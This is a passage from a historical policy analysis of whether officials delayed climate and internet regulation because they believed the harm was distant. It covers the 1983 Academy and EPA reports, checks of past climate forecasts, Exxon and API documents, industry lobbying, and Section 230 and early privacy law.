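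The other chapters of the committee's report also made the danger seem slower to arrive. Revelle expected the sea to rise about half as much as earlier studies had predicted, or less, and thought the West Antarctic ice sheet would last at least two centuries. A panel on detection could not yet attribute any temperature change to carbon dioxide. Nierenberg and colleagues, who defend the report, write that these findings tended to postpone the date by which anyone had to make critical decisions, leaving more time for research and for better options to appear. Their account describes well how a forecast of when harm will arrive can delay policy.

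The EPA expected warming sooner than the Academy did but reached almost the same practical conclusion. It calculated that most policies would barely delay the warming. A complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would cut the expected warming in 2100 from about 5°C to 3.5°C, but the EPA thought such a ban economically and politically impossible. It therefore told the country to prepare for a warmer climate. The Academy's dates implied that it was too early to change energy policy, whereas the EPA's left little time for any change that seemed feasible. The earlier dates did not lead the EPA to recommend cutting emissions, because the obstacle in its analysis was the cost of giving up coal.

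The reception of the two reports suggests that officials chose the forecast that suited them. The *New York Times* printed the Academy's executive summary almost word for word, and the Reagan administration used the report to argue that the EPA had exaggerated. Not all the criticism of the EPA was political. Joseph Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on climate models, accused the agency of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". Respected scientists also preferred the later dates, but the administration had cut research on carbon dioxide before either report appeared.

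### The dispute over *Changing Climate*

Historians have argued about whether the Academy's committee believed what it published. William Nierenberg chaired it, and in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later opposed limits on greenhouse gases. In a 2008 paper, Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that scientists had begun to agree by 1980 that the world should limit carbon dioxide. They alleged that Nierenberg rewrote the summary and conclusions to play down the physical scientists' concerns and favour the economists, because he thought people would easily adapt.

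Nierenberg's children, Nicolas Nierenberg and Victoria Tschinkel, co-wrote the 2010 reply. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but they support much of it with minutes and letters. The Academy first chose Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide in 1979, under a Democratic president, so Reagan's election cannot explain the choice. The committee included economists because Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, drafted the long summary, and Nierenberg edited it. The statement that warming in the lower part of the range was more likely came from the panel on detection, although the 2008 paper described it as Nierenberg's own addition.

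The 2010 paper also denies that there was a consensus for Nierenberg to contradict, and on this point it has the stronger case. JASON, Charney's panel, Schelling's committee and the EPA had not recommended cuts in emissions. Nor had the scientists at an international meeting in Villach, Austria, who thought it "premature to develop a management plan" for carbon dioxide. Individuals such as MacDonald and Woodwell had gone further, but no major scientific body had.

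It is less conclusive about the tone of the summary. Nierenberg wrote in the preface that no major disagreements had emerged, and John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, later said he would not have released the report if anyone had explicitly objected. But members can accept a summary without agreeing with its emphasis. At least one reviewer, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, thought the draft in effect told readers to "cool it", although he also wanted the committee to promote nuclear power. Another thought it should have done more to calm people down. Most of the others found it balanced. Historians cannot tell how far the reviewers' comments changed the report, because neither the exact draft they read nor the committee's written response has been found in the archive.

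The two sides come closest to agreeing about timing. Both accept that Schelling, in his chapter on policy, treated the main changes as lying "beyond the lifetimes of contemporary decision-makers", and that the report advised against early changes in energy policy. They disagree about whether the physical scientists shared his view of the timing. The 2008 paper said they did not. The reply found no source for that claim, and quoted Revelle's remark in 1982 that people could adapt if the West Antarctic ice sheet took several hundred years to disintegrate, but that a large rise in sea level within a century would be a real problem. So at least one of the leading physical scientists also judged the danger partly by its speed.

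The committee's private discussions support this reading. Its minutes for March 1982 record general agreement that "talk about mitigation is premature", and one member was relieved to hear that the chapter on policy would make no recommendations. These documents were written at the time for colleagues rather than the public, and they leave little doubt that the advisers thought it was too early to act. It is less clear whether they thought so because the harm was distant or because so much about it was uncertain, and they probably saw no need to separate the two reasons.

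### A shorter forecast changed the advice first

Soon afterwards, scientists began to expect the warming earlier because they realised that greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, including methane, nitrous oxide and CFCs, mattered much more than they had thought. Abrahamson and Ciborowski (1988), in *The Greenhouse Effect*, wrote that this had "dramatically advanced the time" of the expected warming. They thought a rise of 2 or 3°C was plausible within a few decades.

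This was close to the case the third test calls for, in which the expected date of harm changes and little else does. The new estimate mainly meant that the world had less time. It also increased the warming expected in any given year, so the size of the expected harm changed too, but it did not prove that warming had begun or make coal easier to replace.

The scientists' advice had changed by October 1985, when participants at another international conference, co-organised by the WMO, called for a long-term policy response. Five years earlier, participants at the Villach meeting had thought a plan premature. The earlier advisers had said they would wait while there was time, and scientists in their field reconsidered when the time shortened. This is what we would expect if the advisers were sincere in giving timing as their reason for waiting.

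When Abrahamson and Ciborowski published their book in 1988, at least seven federal agencies had programmes on global warming and Congress had held several hearings, but no government had a policy to slow the release of greenhouse gases for the sake of the climate. The Montreal Protocol would limit CFCs, which are greenhouse gases, but only to protect the ozone layer. The editors partly blamed the lack of an agreed way to think about the choice between preventing warming and adapting to it. They also wrote that electric utilities and the coal industry showed no sign of understanding what was at stake. Three years is a short time for a government to respond to a new forecast, so this failure is only moderate evidence against the timing explanation, and much weaker evidence than what happened over the following decades.

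### After 1988

In June 1988, during a severe drought, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warming of recent years was not natural variation, and that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. A few days later, an international conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Governments set up the IPCC later that year.

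From then on, the main scientific witnesses no longer described warming as something that would begin in the future. But in 1990 the IPCC still thought that unequivocal detection of the human effect might take a decade or more, and most of the serious damage it forecast was well into the next century. An official who wanted to argue that there was plenty of time could have found some support in this, but opponents of limits mostly used other arguments.

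| Year | Decision in the United States | Main objections to binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Joins the United Nations climate convention after resisting binding targets | Cost; unsettled science |
| 1997 | Senate votes 95–0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the economy | Competition; cost |
| 2001 | President George W. Bush rejects the Kyoto Protocol | The same, and gaps in the science |
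| 2010 | Senate abandons a national cap on emissions that the House had passed | Higher energy prices in a weak economy |
| 2026 | EPA repeals its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles | The agency lacks legal authority |

Industrial countries that joined the 1992 climate convention agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but faced no penalty for missing the goal. American emissions in 2000 were well above the 1990 level. The negotiators also agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing action against serious or irreversible damage. They evidently saw scientific doubt as the argument they had to answer, since the convention contains no similar sentence about the harm being far off.

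The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrial countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, which had already made its objections clear. Those objections would have been just as strong if everyone had expected severe damage within ten years. A senator who fears that factories will move to China or India is worried about what other countries will do, and expecting damage sooner would not remove that worry.

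The first binding federal limits on greenhouse gases followed a Supreme Court ruling in 2007 that the gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act of 1970. The EPA found in 2009 that they endangered public health and welfare, and it set limits for new vehicles the next year. Its attempt to limit emissions from power stations failed after the Supreme Court suspended the rule in 2016 and narrowed the agency's powers in 2022. That year Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy instead of limits, and it cut many of the credits back in 2025.

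The limits on vehicles lasted until 2026. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to undo its 2009 finding, and the Department of Energy simultaneously released a report on "scientific certainties and uncertainties" (California Air Resources Board, 2025, commenting on the report). The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, mainly arguing that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate these gases to protect the global climate. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court. The United States had left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming, for a second time that January, and President Trump had also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Sixty-one years after Revelle's group reported to the White House, the federal government once again had no limits on carbon dioxide from new cars, but this time hardly anyone in the debate claimed that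 the effects were too far off to matter.

### How much did distance matter?

The first federal limits came 45 years after the 1965 report and 22 years after Hansen's testimony. A belief that warming was far off can explain at most the 23 years before he testified. Even in that period, the people with the power to decide usually gave other reasons. Press wrote about uncertainty, Gore about the scale of the measures needed, and the EPA's analysts about the impossibility of banning coal. The belief that warming was distant mattered most to the Academy's advisers, whose reports made it respectable to wait.

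The treatment of CFCs in the same period also suggests that the distance of the harm was not the main obstacle. American agencies banned most CFC spray cans even though half the expected ozone loss was 50 years away. At the start of the 1980s, a common estimate was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double in about 55 years, but the same government set no limits on emissions. Most spray cans could use a cheaper propellant, while the country relied on fossil fuels for most of its energy.

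Other countries' policies after 1988 offer a partial test of whether the news that warming had begun made a difference. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991. No country had taxed carbon while warming still seemed remote, so the news may have helped where other conditions were favourable. Sweden and Norway could generate most of their electricity without fossil fuels, and all three governments had use for the revenue. The United States received the same news, but it had a large coal industry, cheap petrol and a Senate unwilling to raise energy prices. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a broad energy tax, but the Senate would not accept it, and Congress instead raised the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents a gallon.

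The belief that harm was distant may have done more damage indirectly. While advisers were recommending research, companies kept building power stations. A coal plant that opened in October 1983, when *Changing Climate* appeared, and ran for 40 years would have closed in October 2023. Organised opposition to limits, with oil companies prominent in it, also formed soon after Hansen testified. A government that had started imposing limits in 1980 would have faced less of this opposition, but it would also have had fewer alternatives to coal and weaker evidence to offer voters.

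## Were the climate forecasts wrong, and how did industry use them?

The advisers who thought it too early to act on carbon dioxide in 1980 and 1983 relied on forecasts that put serious warming decades away. Most early projections were roughly right, and the best-known errors put warming too early, so the delay probably can't be blamed mainly on forecasts that put it too far off. Exxon's scientists had equally good forecasts. In 1980 a consultant also warned the oil industry's trade association that there might be no time to spare even if the harm was 50 years away.

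### How the projections compared with later warming

A temperature projection depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on how much gas people release. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that some early modellers assumed carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020. It reached about 414, so they would have projected too much warming even with perfect physics.

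Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested both parts. They examined published projections from models dating from 1970 to 2007 that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. Their main comparison covered 17 projections and left out the one from 2007, because ten years of data were too few to judge it. They compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They counted a projection as a match if the difference between its trend and the measured trend was within the uncertainties.

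Ten of the 17 projections matched. Four predicted too much warming and three too little.

The second comparison allowed for wrong guesses about emissions. It used the "forcing", which is the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so the researchers calculated

implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

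Suppose a model predicted 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of forcing, for which the formula gives 1.85°C. If people then released less gas than expected, and the world warmed by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts, the formula would again give 1.85°C. The temperature forecast would have been 50% too high, but the model would have correctly related warming to forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

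James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in his testimony to Congress, is the best-known inaccurate climate forecast. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Governments had agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs, so part of the error probably arose because that policy worked. If warming is steady, an error of this size means that a temperature forecast to arrive in 35 years will take about 54.

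Some early forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which raised their projections of warming. They also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which lowered the projections, so the two errors partly cancelled.

An official deciding how long to wait needs a date, so the simple comparison of temperatures is the fairer test here. On that test, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, which is a respectable but imperfect result. Hausfather and colleagues found no general tendency to predict too much or too little warming, so the models did not systematically overstate how much time governments had.

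### Checking the dates

Roger Revelle's group told the White House in 1965 that the air in 2000 would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide than in the nineteenth century. Air trapped in Antarctic ice puts the concentration in 1850 at about 285 parts per million. The observatory at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 in 2000. The rise was therefore

(370 − 285) ÷ 285 = 0.30, or 30%.

The group's forecast was right or slightly too cautious, depending on the starting year. Carbon dioxide rose by exactly 25% between 1900, when it was about 296 parts per million, and 2000. Counting from 1850, it passed the 25% mark in about 1992, eight years early.

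The dates forecast in 1983 are still in the future, but we can already check them roughly against measurements. Atmospheric carbon dioxide averaged about 427 parts per million (ppm) in 2025 and had risen by about 2.6 ppm a year over the previous decade. The WMO put the global temperature in 2025 at about 1.44°C above the 1850 to 1900 average, and climate scientists estimate that human activity is adding about 0.27°C a decade. The last column of the table extends these trends.

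| Forecast | Expected date | Date or level at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles (usual assumption before 1983) | 2035 | Mid-2070s |
| Carbon dioxide doubles (EPA, 1983) | 2060 | Mid-2070s |
| Carbon dioxide doubles (Academy, 1983) | 2070 | Mid-2070s |
| Warming of 2°C (EPA, 1983) | 2040 | About 2046 |
| Warming of more than 5°C (EPA, 1983) | 2100 | About 3.5°C in 2100 |

The Academy's economists made the best forecast of carbon dioxide. The assumption they replaced was off by about 40 years. The EPA's date for 2°C of warming looks less than a decade early if warming is measured from the nineteenth century, but about 20 years early if it is measured from 1980, when the world had already warmed by about 0.4°C. The administration had some grounds for calling the EPA's dates overblown, at least for the end of the twenty-first century. But the EPA was much closer on the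 first 2°C, which mattered most to anyone planning a power station in 1983.

### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon ran its own climate research from the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected 32 of the company's internal documents and 72 scientific papers by its staff. Twelve of these documents and papers, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 testable projections. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

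The researchers applied the same two tests as Hausfather and colleagues. Ten of the 16 projections matched later temperatures, and 12 matched after allowing for differences in forcing. The published accuracy ranges from 63 to 83%, depending on the test and on whether several scenarios in one graph count separately. On average, the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in independent research. The oldest, which an Exxon scientist showed to managers in 1977, was among the least accurate and predicted far too much warming.

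Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would be distinguishable from natural changes in climate. Across 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995.

The company said something different in public. An internal memo in 1988 advised it to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Rex Tillerson, a later chief executive, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's scientists had made a projection in 1982 that implied a difference of 1.3°C.

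ExxonMobil rejects the claim that it knew one thing and said another. When the study appeared, a spokesman said that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company also pointed to its 2019 court victory, in which a New York judge found that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors about how it planned for the cost of climate rules. The judge ruled on the company's accounts, not its statements about science, so the ruling does little to rebut the study. Two of the study's three authors have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason for caution, but the study applied a published method to public documents, so others can check the calculations.

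Exxon's forecasts were also less secret than often suggested. The projection that best matched later temperatures appeared in a 1985 book published by the US Department of Energy. The government therefore had access to much the same forecasts as the company, so the secrecy of Exxon's internal memos cannot explain why officials thought warming was distant. Exxon's public statements are more likely to have influenced them, but in those the company mostly cast doubt on the warming itself and said little about when it would come.

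### The 1980 minutes

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil industry trade association, had a task force on carbon dioxide. Six people attended its meeting at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 29 February 1980, according to the API's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980). They included representatives of Exxon, Texaco and Sohio, and a consultant, J. A. Laurman, whose charts gave dates for three levels of warming.

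| Warming | Expected date | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2005 | Barely noticeable |
| 2.5°C | 2038 | Major economic consequences, varying by region |
| 5°C | 2067 | Globally catastrophic |

Laurman warned that the climate models could be badly wrong, and put the chance of 2.5°C of warming by 2005 at one in ten. His dates were too early. The world reached 1°C in about 2015 and, at the recent pace, would reach 2.5°C in the mid-2060s. Another of his charts showed a 2.5°C rise halting world economic growth in about 2025. That did not happen, and the chart was inconsistent with his own date of 2038 for 2.5°C of warming.

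Laurman had assumed that carbon dioxide releases would grow by 3% a year. Since 1980, emissions from fossil fuels have grown at about half that rate. He had noted that the immediate problem would be much easier if fossil fuel use grew by 2% a year or less. Climate Files' *1980 API CO2 and Climate Task Force* describes this as a 2% cut in fuel use, but he was referring to slower growth.

Laurman's chart on policy is the clearest discussion of lead time in the early climate record. In it, he called the danger "relatively far away" and put significant effects roughly 50 years off. He then asked how much time there was to act, and answered that, according to market penetration theory, "there is no leeway". Market penetration time here means the time a new energy source needs to win a large share of the market. Laurman concluded that the case for immediate action depended on whether market penetration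 really took so long, and on the discount rate. Economists debating whether to defer emission cuts were still disputing both points in the 1990s.

The oil companies' representatives therefore heard in a single presentation that the harm was distant and that this might not justify waiting. The minutes do not record whether they agreed, but the task force suggested research on how long a new energy source would take to spread worldwide. Bruce Bailey of Texaco proposed that the task force help develop rules for cleaning up fuels. Inside Climate News' *Exxon’s Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too* takes this as a sign that the industry might have accepted some responsibility for emissions, which is a generous reading of one line in the minutes. The historian Benjamin Franta found that, in public that year, the API suggested the country could safely expand its use of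 coal and synthetic fuels.

### From doubtful science to high costs

Industry's arguments for delay changed in a less orderly way than people often describe, judging by the papers of the Global Climate Coalition, the main American industry group opposed to limits on emissions. In the usual description, industry argued first that the effects were far off, then that the science was unsettled, and then that action cost too much. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, traced the coalition's history using congressional testimony, tax records, archives and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers set it up in June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony, and within two years it had 79 members. Electric utilities and coal, steel and rail businesses made up about 45% of the membership on average, and oil and gas about 15%.

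The coalition used the arguments about science and cost together from the start. In July 1989 it published a study of how much a 20% cut in emissions would raise electricity prices, and told Congress that the evidence of harm was inconclusive. By 1990 it had added a third argument, that developing countries must also take part. Its main arguments did not include the claim that the harm was far off. By then Hansen had said that warming was already under way, so disputing the warming made more sense for opponents than saying it would come later.

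The coalition's advisers accepted more of the science in private than the coalition did in public. In December 1995, a scientist at Mobil drafted a guide to climate science for the coalition's members. The draft said that the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions were "well established and cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. It also rejected the theories of well-known sceptics. Members removed both passages before releasing the guide, and the coalition's public bulletin that month cited two of the same sceptics. Brulle writes that the draft treated human-caused warming as an established fact. This slightly overstates the draft's position, because it also discussed the remaining uncertainties and showed members how to emphasise them.

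After the IPCC's 1995 finding, it became harder to argue that the science was too uncertain. The coalition accused Ben Santer, the crucial chapter's lead author, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended him, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. BP left the coalition that October. In 1997 the coalition's allies ran a $13 million advertising campaign that focused on petrol prices and the exemption for developing countries, with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Cost had become the main argument against the Kyoto Protocol, though Raymond and Tillerson still expressed doubts about the science in later remarks.

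### Studies that counted only the costs

The economic studies still described harm as distant. Franta (2021), in *Weaponizing economics*, traced the work of Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that the API first hired in 1991 to study climate policy. Its economist David Montgomery estimated that a 20% cut in carbon dioxide would require a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national output by 1.7% in 2020. He also claimed that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100. In *USA Today* in 1992, he called the benefits "uncertain, distant, and potentially small".

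This economic argument depended mostly on when the benefits would arrive, and Montgomery had little evidence for that date. At a discount rate of 5%, a benefit of $100 in 2100 would have been worth about 50 cents in 1991, so almost any cost would have outweighed it.

Later studies by the firm left out the benefits altogether. One of its economists, Paul Bernstein, told Franta that he stood by the cost estimates but regretted that he could not "tell what I feel is the whole story". Opponents of climate policy used the models to judge whether a target was worth reaching, but the models could properly compare only the costs of different ways to reach it.

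The studies also assumed that clean energy would always be expensive. In a 1997 model, the alternative to fossil fuels cost six times as much, and in a more optimistic version it cost four times as much forever. Today, new solar and wind farms produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil fuel plants in most of the world. A model in which prices never fall leaves out any gain from learning by doing.

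In another report, for American carmakers in 1997, the firm saw no need to reduce emissions below their expected path "until well after 2010". Wigley, Richels and Edmonds had made a similar case for deferral the year before, but theirs required immediate research and cleaner new equipment, which the firm's report left out.

Industry money does not explain all the high estimates. In 1991 the Department of Energy put the necessary tax at $500 a ton, more than twice Montgomery's figure. Bernstein pointed out that a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced similar results, though it too had funding from fossil fuel companies. Franta discloses that he has worked as an expert for climate litigation. His strongest point is that the API and its allies often presented the studies to the public as independent work.

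### Did the campaign change policy?

Documents show that politicians used the industry's arguments. It is harder to show that they would have decided differently without them.

Senator Chuck Hagel cited Charles River Associates when he argued for the Senate's 1997 resolution on climate treaties. The coalition's chief, William O'Keefe, said it met members of Congress every week and helped gather support. Lobbying may have affected the resolution's wording or the size of the majority, but it passed by 95 votes to 0, so the Senate probably did not need much persuading. The coalition's members seem to have thought so too. When it tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, most companies saw no need because they believed the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

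The most direct evidence concerns President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. That June, State Department officials prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition. Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting* reports that they included the line "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". An official document from the time is much better evidence than a lobbyist's own claim of influence. However, officials wrote the line to please the coalition, and it claims only partial influence.

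Bush gave other reasons. In a letter that March, published by the White House (2001), he cited the Senate vote, called the treaty unfair and ineffective, and mentioned the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The Heritage Foundation's *Administration Speaks with Forked Tongue on Global Warming* (2002) later criticized him for that phrase. His economic adviser, Lawrence Lindsey, said that economists from the Clinton White House had helped by conceding that the treaty would cost more than they had claimed, according to USA Today's *Ex-Clinton Aides Admit Kyoto Treaty Flawed* (2001). Cost, fairness and scientific doubt were also the coalition's main arguments. This overlap is consistent with industry influence, but Bush may instead have already opposed the treaty and adopted the most convenient arguments.

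The API and other groups spent millions of dollars campaigning against the energy tax that President Clinton proposed in 1993. They used Montgomery's estimate of nearly 400,000 lost jobs and targeted Democratic senators in closely contested states. The Senate then dropped the tax. This is a more convincing case of influence than the 95–0 vote, because senators who fear losing their seats have a clear reason to change their minds. In later debates, senators quoted the firm's figures before voting down limits on emissions by 55 to 43 in 2003 and by 60 to 38 in 2005, but most of the senators who quoted them already opposed limits.

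The coalition told the manufacturers' association that it had played a "pivotal role" in keeping Clinton's 1993 climate plan voluntary, but it depended on members' fees and so had a reason to exaggerate its influence. Brulle acknowledges that many other factors also mattered. There is good evidence that industry helped defeat particular measures, but weaker evidence that the United States would have adopted strict limits without industry's opposition.

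### Why an accurate forecast could still mislead

In 1980, Laurman's date for major economic damage was 58 years away. Ha-Duong and colleagues cited evidence that new energy sources had taken about 50 years to spread without help from policy. By those figures, governments had eight years to spare and would have needed some of them to pass laws.

Waiting for visible effects would have used up far more time. Laurman expected warming to be barely noticeable in 2005 and to cause major damage 33 years later. A government that started acting in 2005 would have been 17 years late, even with an accurate forecast and a response at the first clear sign of harm.

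Warming has been slower than Laurman predicted, which has given governments more time. At the recent pace, about 50 years will separate the first 1°C of warming from 2.5°C. That is just long enough to replace the energy system at the past rate, and it leaves no time for passing laws or for the further warming that the oceans delay. Subsidies and cheaper technology can speed up the change, but only if somebody starts paying for them early. Exxon's average projection of 0.20°C a decade puts 1°C of warming 50 years away, which sounds distant even though a new energy source has needed just as long to replace an old one.

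## Did anyone think the harms of social media were far off?

Official records contain little evidence that governments misjudged the timing of social media's harms, although people often say they did. Officials who put off climate policy, by contrast, had dated forecasts. The United States made its main early choices about the internet between 1995 and 2001, before Facebook existed, and the officials involved were mostly worried about harms that had already begun. They held back because they thought government would be too slow, didn't know how to write a workable law, and wanted the internet to grow.

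### Section 230

In the summer of 1995, Congress was rewriting the law on telephones and broadcasting when *Time* magazine ran a cover story on online pornography. The Senate had already voted for a proposal by James Exon of Nebraska to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors. In the House, Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, wanted online services to screen material themselves.

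Two court rulings had given online services a reason not to screen their users' posts. Representative Christopher Cox described the rulings in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1995). A federal court had found that CompuServe, which did not screen posts, was not liable for defamation in them. A New York court then found that its competitor Prodigy could be liable in a $200 million case because it did screen posts. Under the Cox–Wyden amendment, a service would not count as the publisher of what its users wrote, and it would not be liable for removing offensive material in good faith. The amendment became law in February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act.

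Supporters of the amendment described children's exposure to pornography as a present danger. Wyden said his own children had found chat rooms that made their parents cringe, and he promised a plan that would help families "today". Cox used the pacing problem as a reason to oppose a larger role for regulators, saying "I do not think the Federal Government will get there in time". Nobody in the debate argued that Congress could wait because the harm was distant.

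Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, came closest to discussing future harms. He supported the amendment but disliked a clause that barred the Federal Communications Commission from regulating the internet. He said that telephone, cable and the internet might merge, and that Congress should keep "an opportunity down the line" to look at the results. He did not say when Congress might need to act. The final law left out the clause but kept a statement of policy, which GovInfo reproduces, that the internet market should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Only four members of the House voted against the amendment, according to the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995).

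Cox and Wyden had mostly talked about protecting services that tried to remove bad material. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law more broadly, holding that it protected a service even if the service had failed to act on a complaint about a defamatory post. Courts generally followed that reading for the next two decades, so social networks developed under a protection that Congress had designed for the bulletin boards of 1995.

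### Early laws for children

Congress also passed Exon's ban, as part of the same act. The Supreme Court struck down the ban's main provisions in June 1997 because they would have suppressed much lawful speech between adults. Congress tried again in 1998 to regulate what children could see online, with a narrower law on commercial websites, and the courts blocked that on free speech grounds too.

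Privacy was easier to regulate because a law on data collection did not restrict speech in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, had found that most websites for children collected personal information. The FTC (1998) reported that its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, supported a children's privacy bill because it "places parents in control". The original bill covered children under 16 and required parental consent for those under 13, according to ProPublica's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998*. The version that Congress passed that October covered only children under 13, which left out the teenagers who would be at the centre of the later argument about social media.

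The children's privacy law took effect in April 2000, almost four years before Facebook launched. Lawmakers did not need a forecast to write it, because websites were already collecting children's data.

### The FTC asks for a privacy law and then changes its mind

The FTC first let companies regulate themselves on adults' privacy. In 1998 it found that 92% of commercial websites collected personal information and only 14% told visitors anything about how they used it. It still asked Congress to hold off on legislation, and did so again in 1999.

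The Federal Trade Commission changed its position, by three votes to two, in *Privacy Online* (2000). It wanted every commercial site to tell people what data it collected, offer them a choice about further uses, let them see and correct their data, and keep the data secure. In its random sample of busy websites, only 20% did all four at least in part, and only 8% displayed the seal of a programme that checked compliance.

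This report included a forecast of harm in the near future. The commission cited an estimate that fears about privacy could cost online shops up to $18 billion in sales by 2002, compared with projected total sales of $40 billion, and used the figure as a reason to act. The harm was expected to affect shops as much as their customers. The commission did not estimate when the misuse of data might become worse, either in its account of consumers' worries or in its recommendations.

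Orson Swindle (2000), one of the two commissioners who objected, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* and saw no good reason to give up on self-regulation. The following year President George W. Bush appointed a new chairman, Timothy Muris, who withdrew the commission's support for a law. That October, Muris (2001) said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation".

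Muris thought it was "too soon" for a new law because nobody knew how to write a good one. A recent statute on financial privacy had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", and he wanted to study that failure first. He also saw little sense in regulating websites more strictly than shops, and worried about the cost now that the internet's growth was slowing. He didn't think the harm was far off. Earlier in the same speech he had described stalking, identity theft and junk email as current problems, and said the FTC had received more than 100,000 complaints and inquiries about identity theft. He planned to put 50% more resources into privacy, largely to enforce existing laws.

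Muris was relying on the option value of waiting. He met one of its conditions by naming something he expected to learn from, a workshop that December on the financial notices. According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners replied that without a new law, companies that already treated data fairly would be at a disadvantage.

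A change of administration reversed the FTC's position, as it had the EPA's in 1981. But the FTC could only make recommendations, and Congress could have passed a privacy law without its support. Muris spoke less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when most legislators were more interested in security.

### What people expected of social networks

MySpace reached 1 million monthly users in 2004 and Facebook reached 1 billion in 2012, according to ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*. Politicians became alarmed near the start of this growth. In July 2006, two months before Facebook opened to the general public, the House voted 410 to 15 to require schools and libraries that received federal funding to restrict children's access to social networks. Members feared sexual predators and thought the danger was immediate. The Senate never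 passed the bill.

Most of the later laws address other harms, such as the misuse of personal data, political manipulation and damage to teenagers' mental health. Few people in 2006 connected these with social networks. Psychologists had raised a concern similar to the last one even earlier. In a study published in 1998, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University followed 169 people during their first year or two online and found that those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers followed up with the same people a few years later, most of the bad effects had disappeared. An official who read both studies could reasonably have concluded that the first was a false alarm.

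Technology companies were also still popular in 2015, when 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought they had a positive effect on the country, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. A legislator who shared that opinion had no reason to ask when the harm would arrive. Of the four beliefs that people confuse, "the harm is small" and "nobody has thought of the harm" fit the record for these years much better than "the harm is far off" does.

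The 1995 debate, the FTC's 2000 case for a law and Muris's speech contain no estimate of when online services would cause the harms now attributed to social media. Later speeches in Congress described the harm as already present. In the Congressional Record's *Children and Teen's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2024), Markey, by then a senator, told colleagues that children were suffering "an acute mental health crisis". A committee or company could still have a memo in its files that put the harm decades away. Without one, the timing explanation fails the first of the four tests, which is whether decision-makers believed the harm was distant.

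### How long the rules took

Two disclosures did much to change politicians' opinion of social media. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, up to 87 million by Facebook's estimate. Most had never taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but were Facebook friends of people who had.

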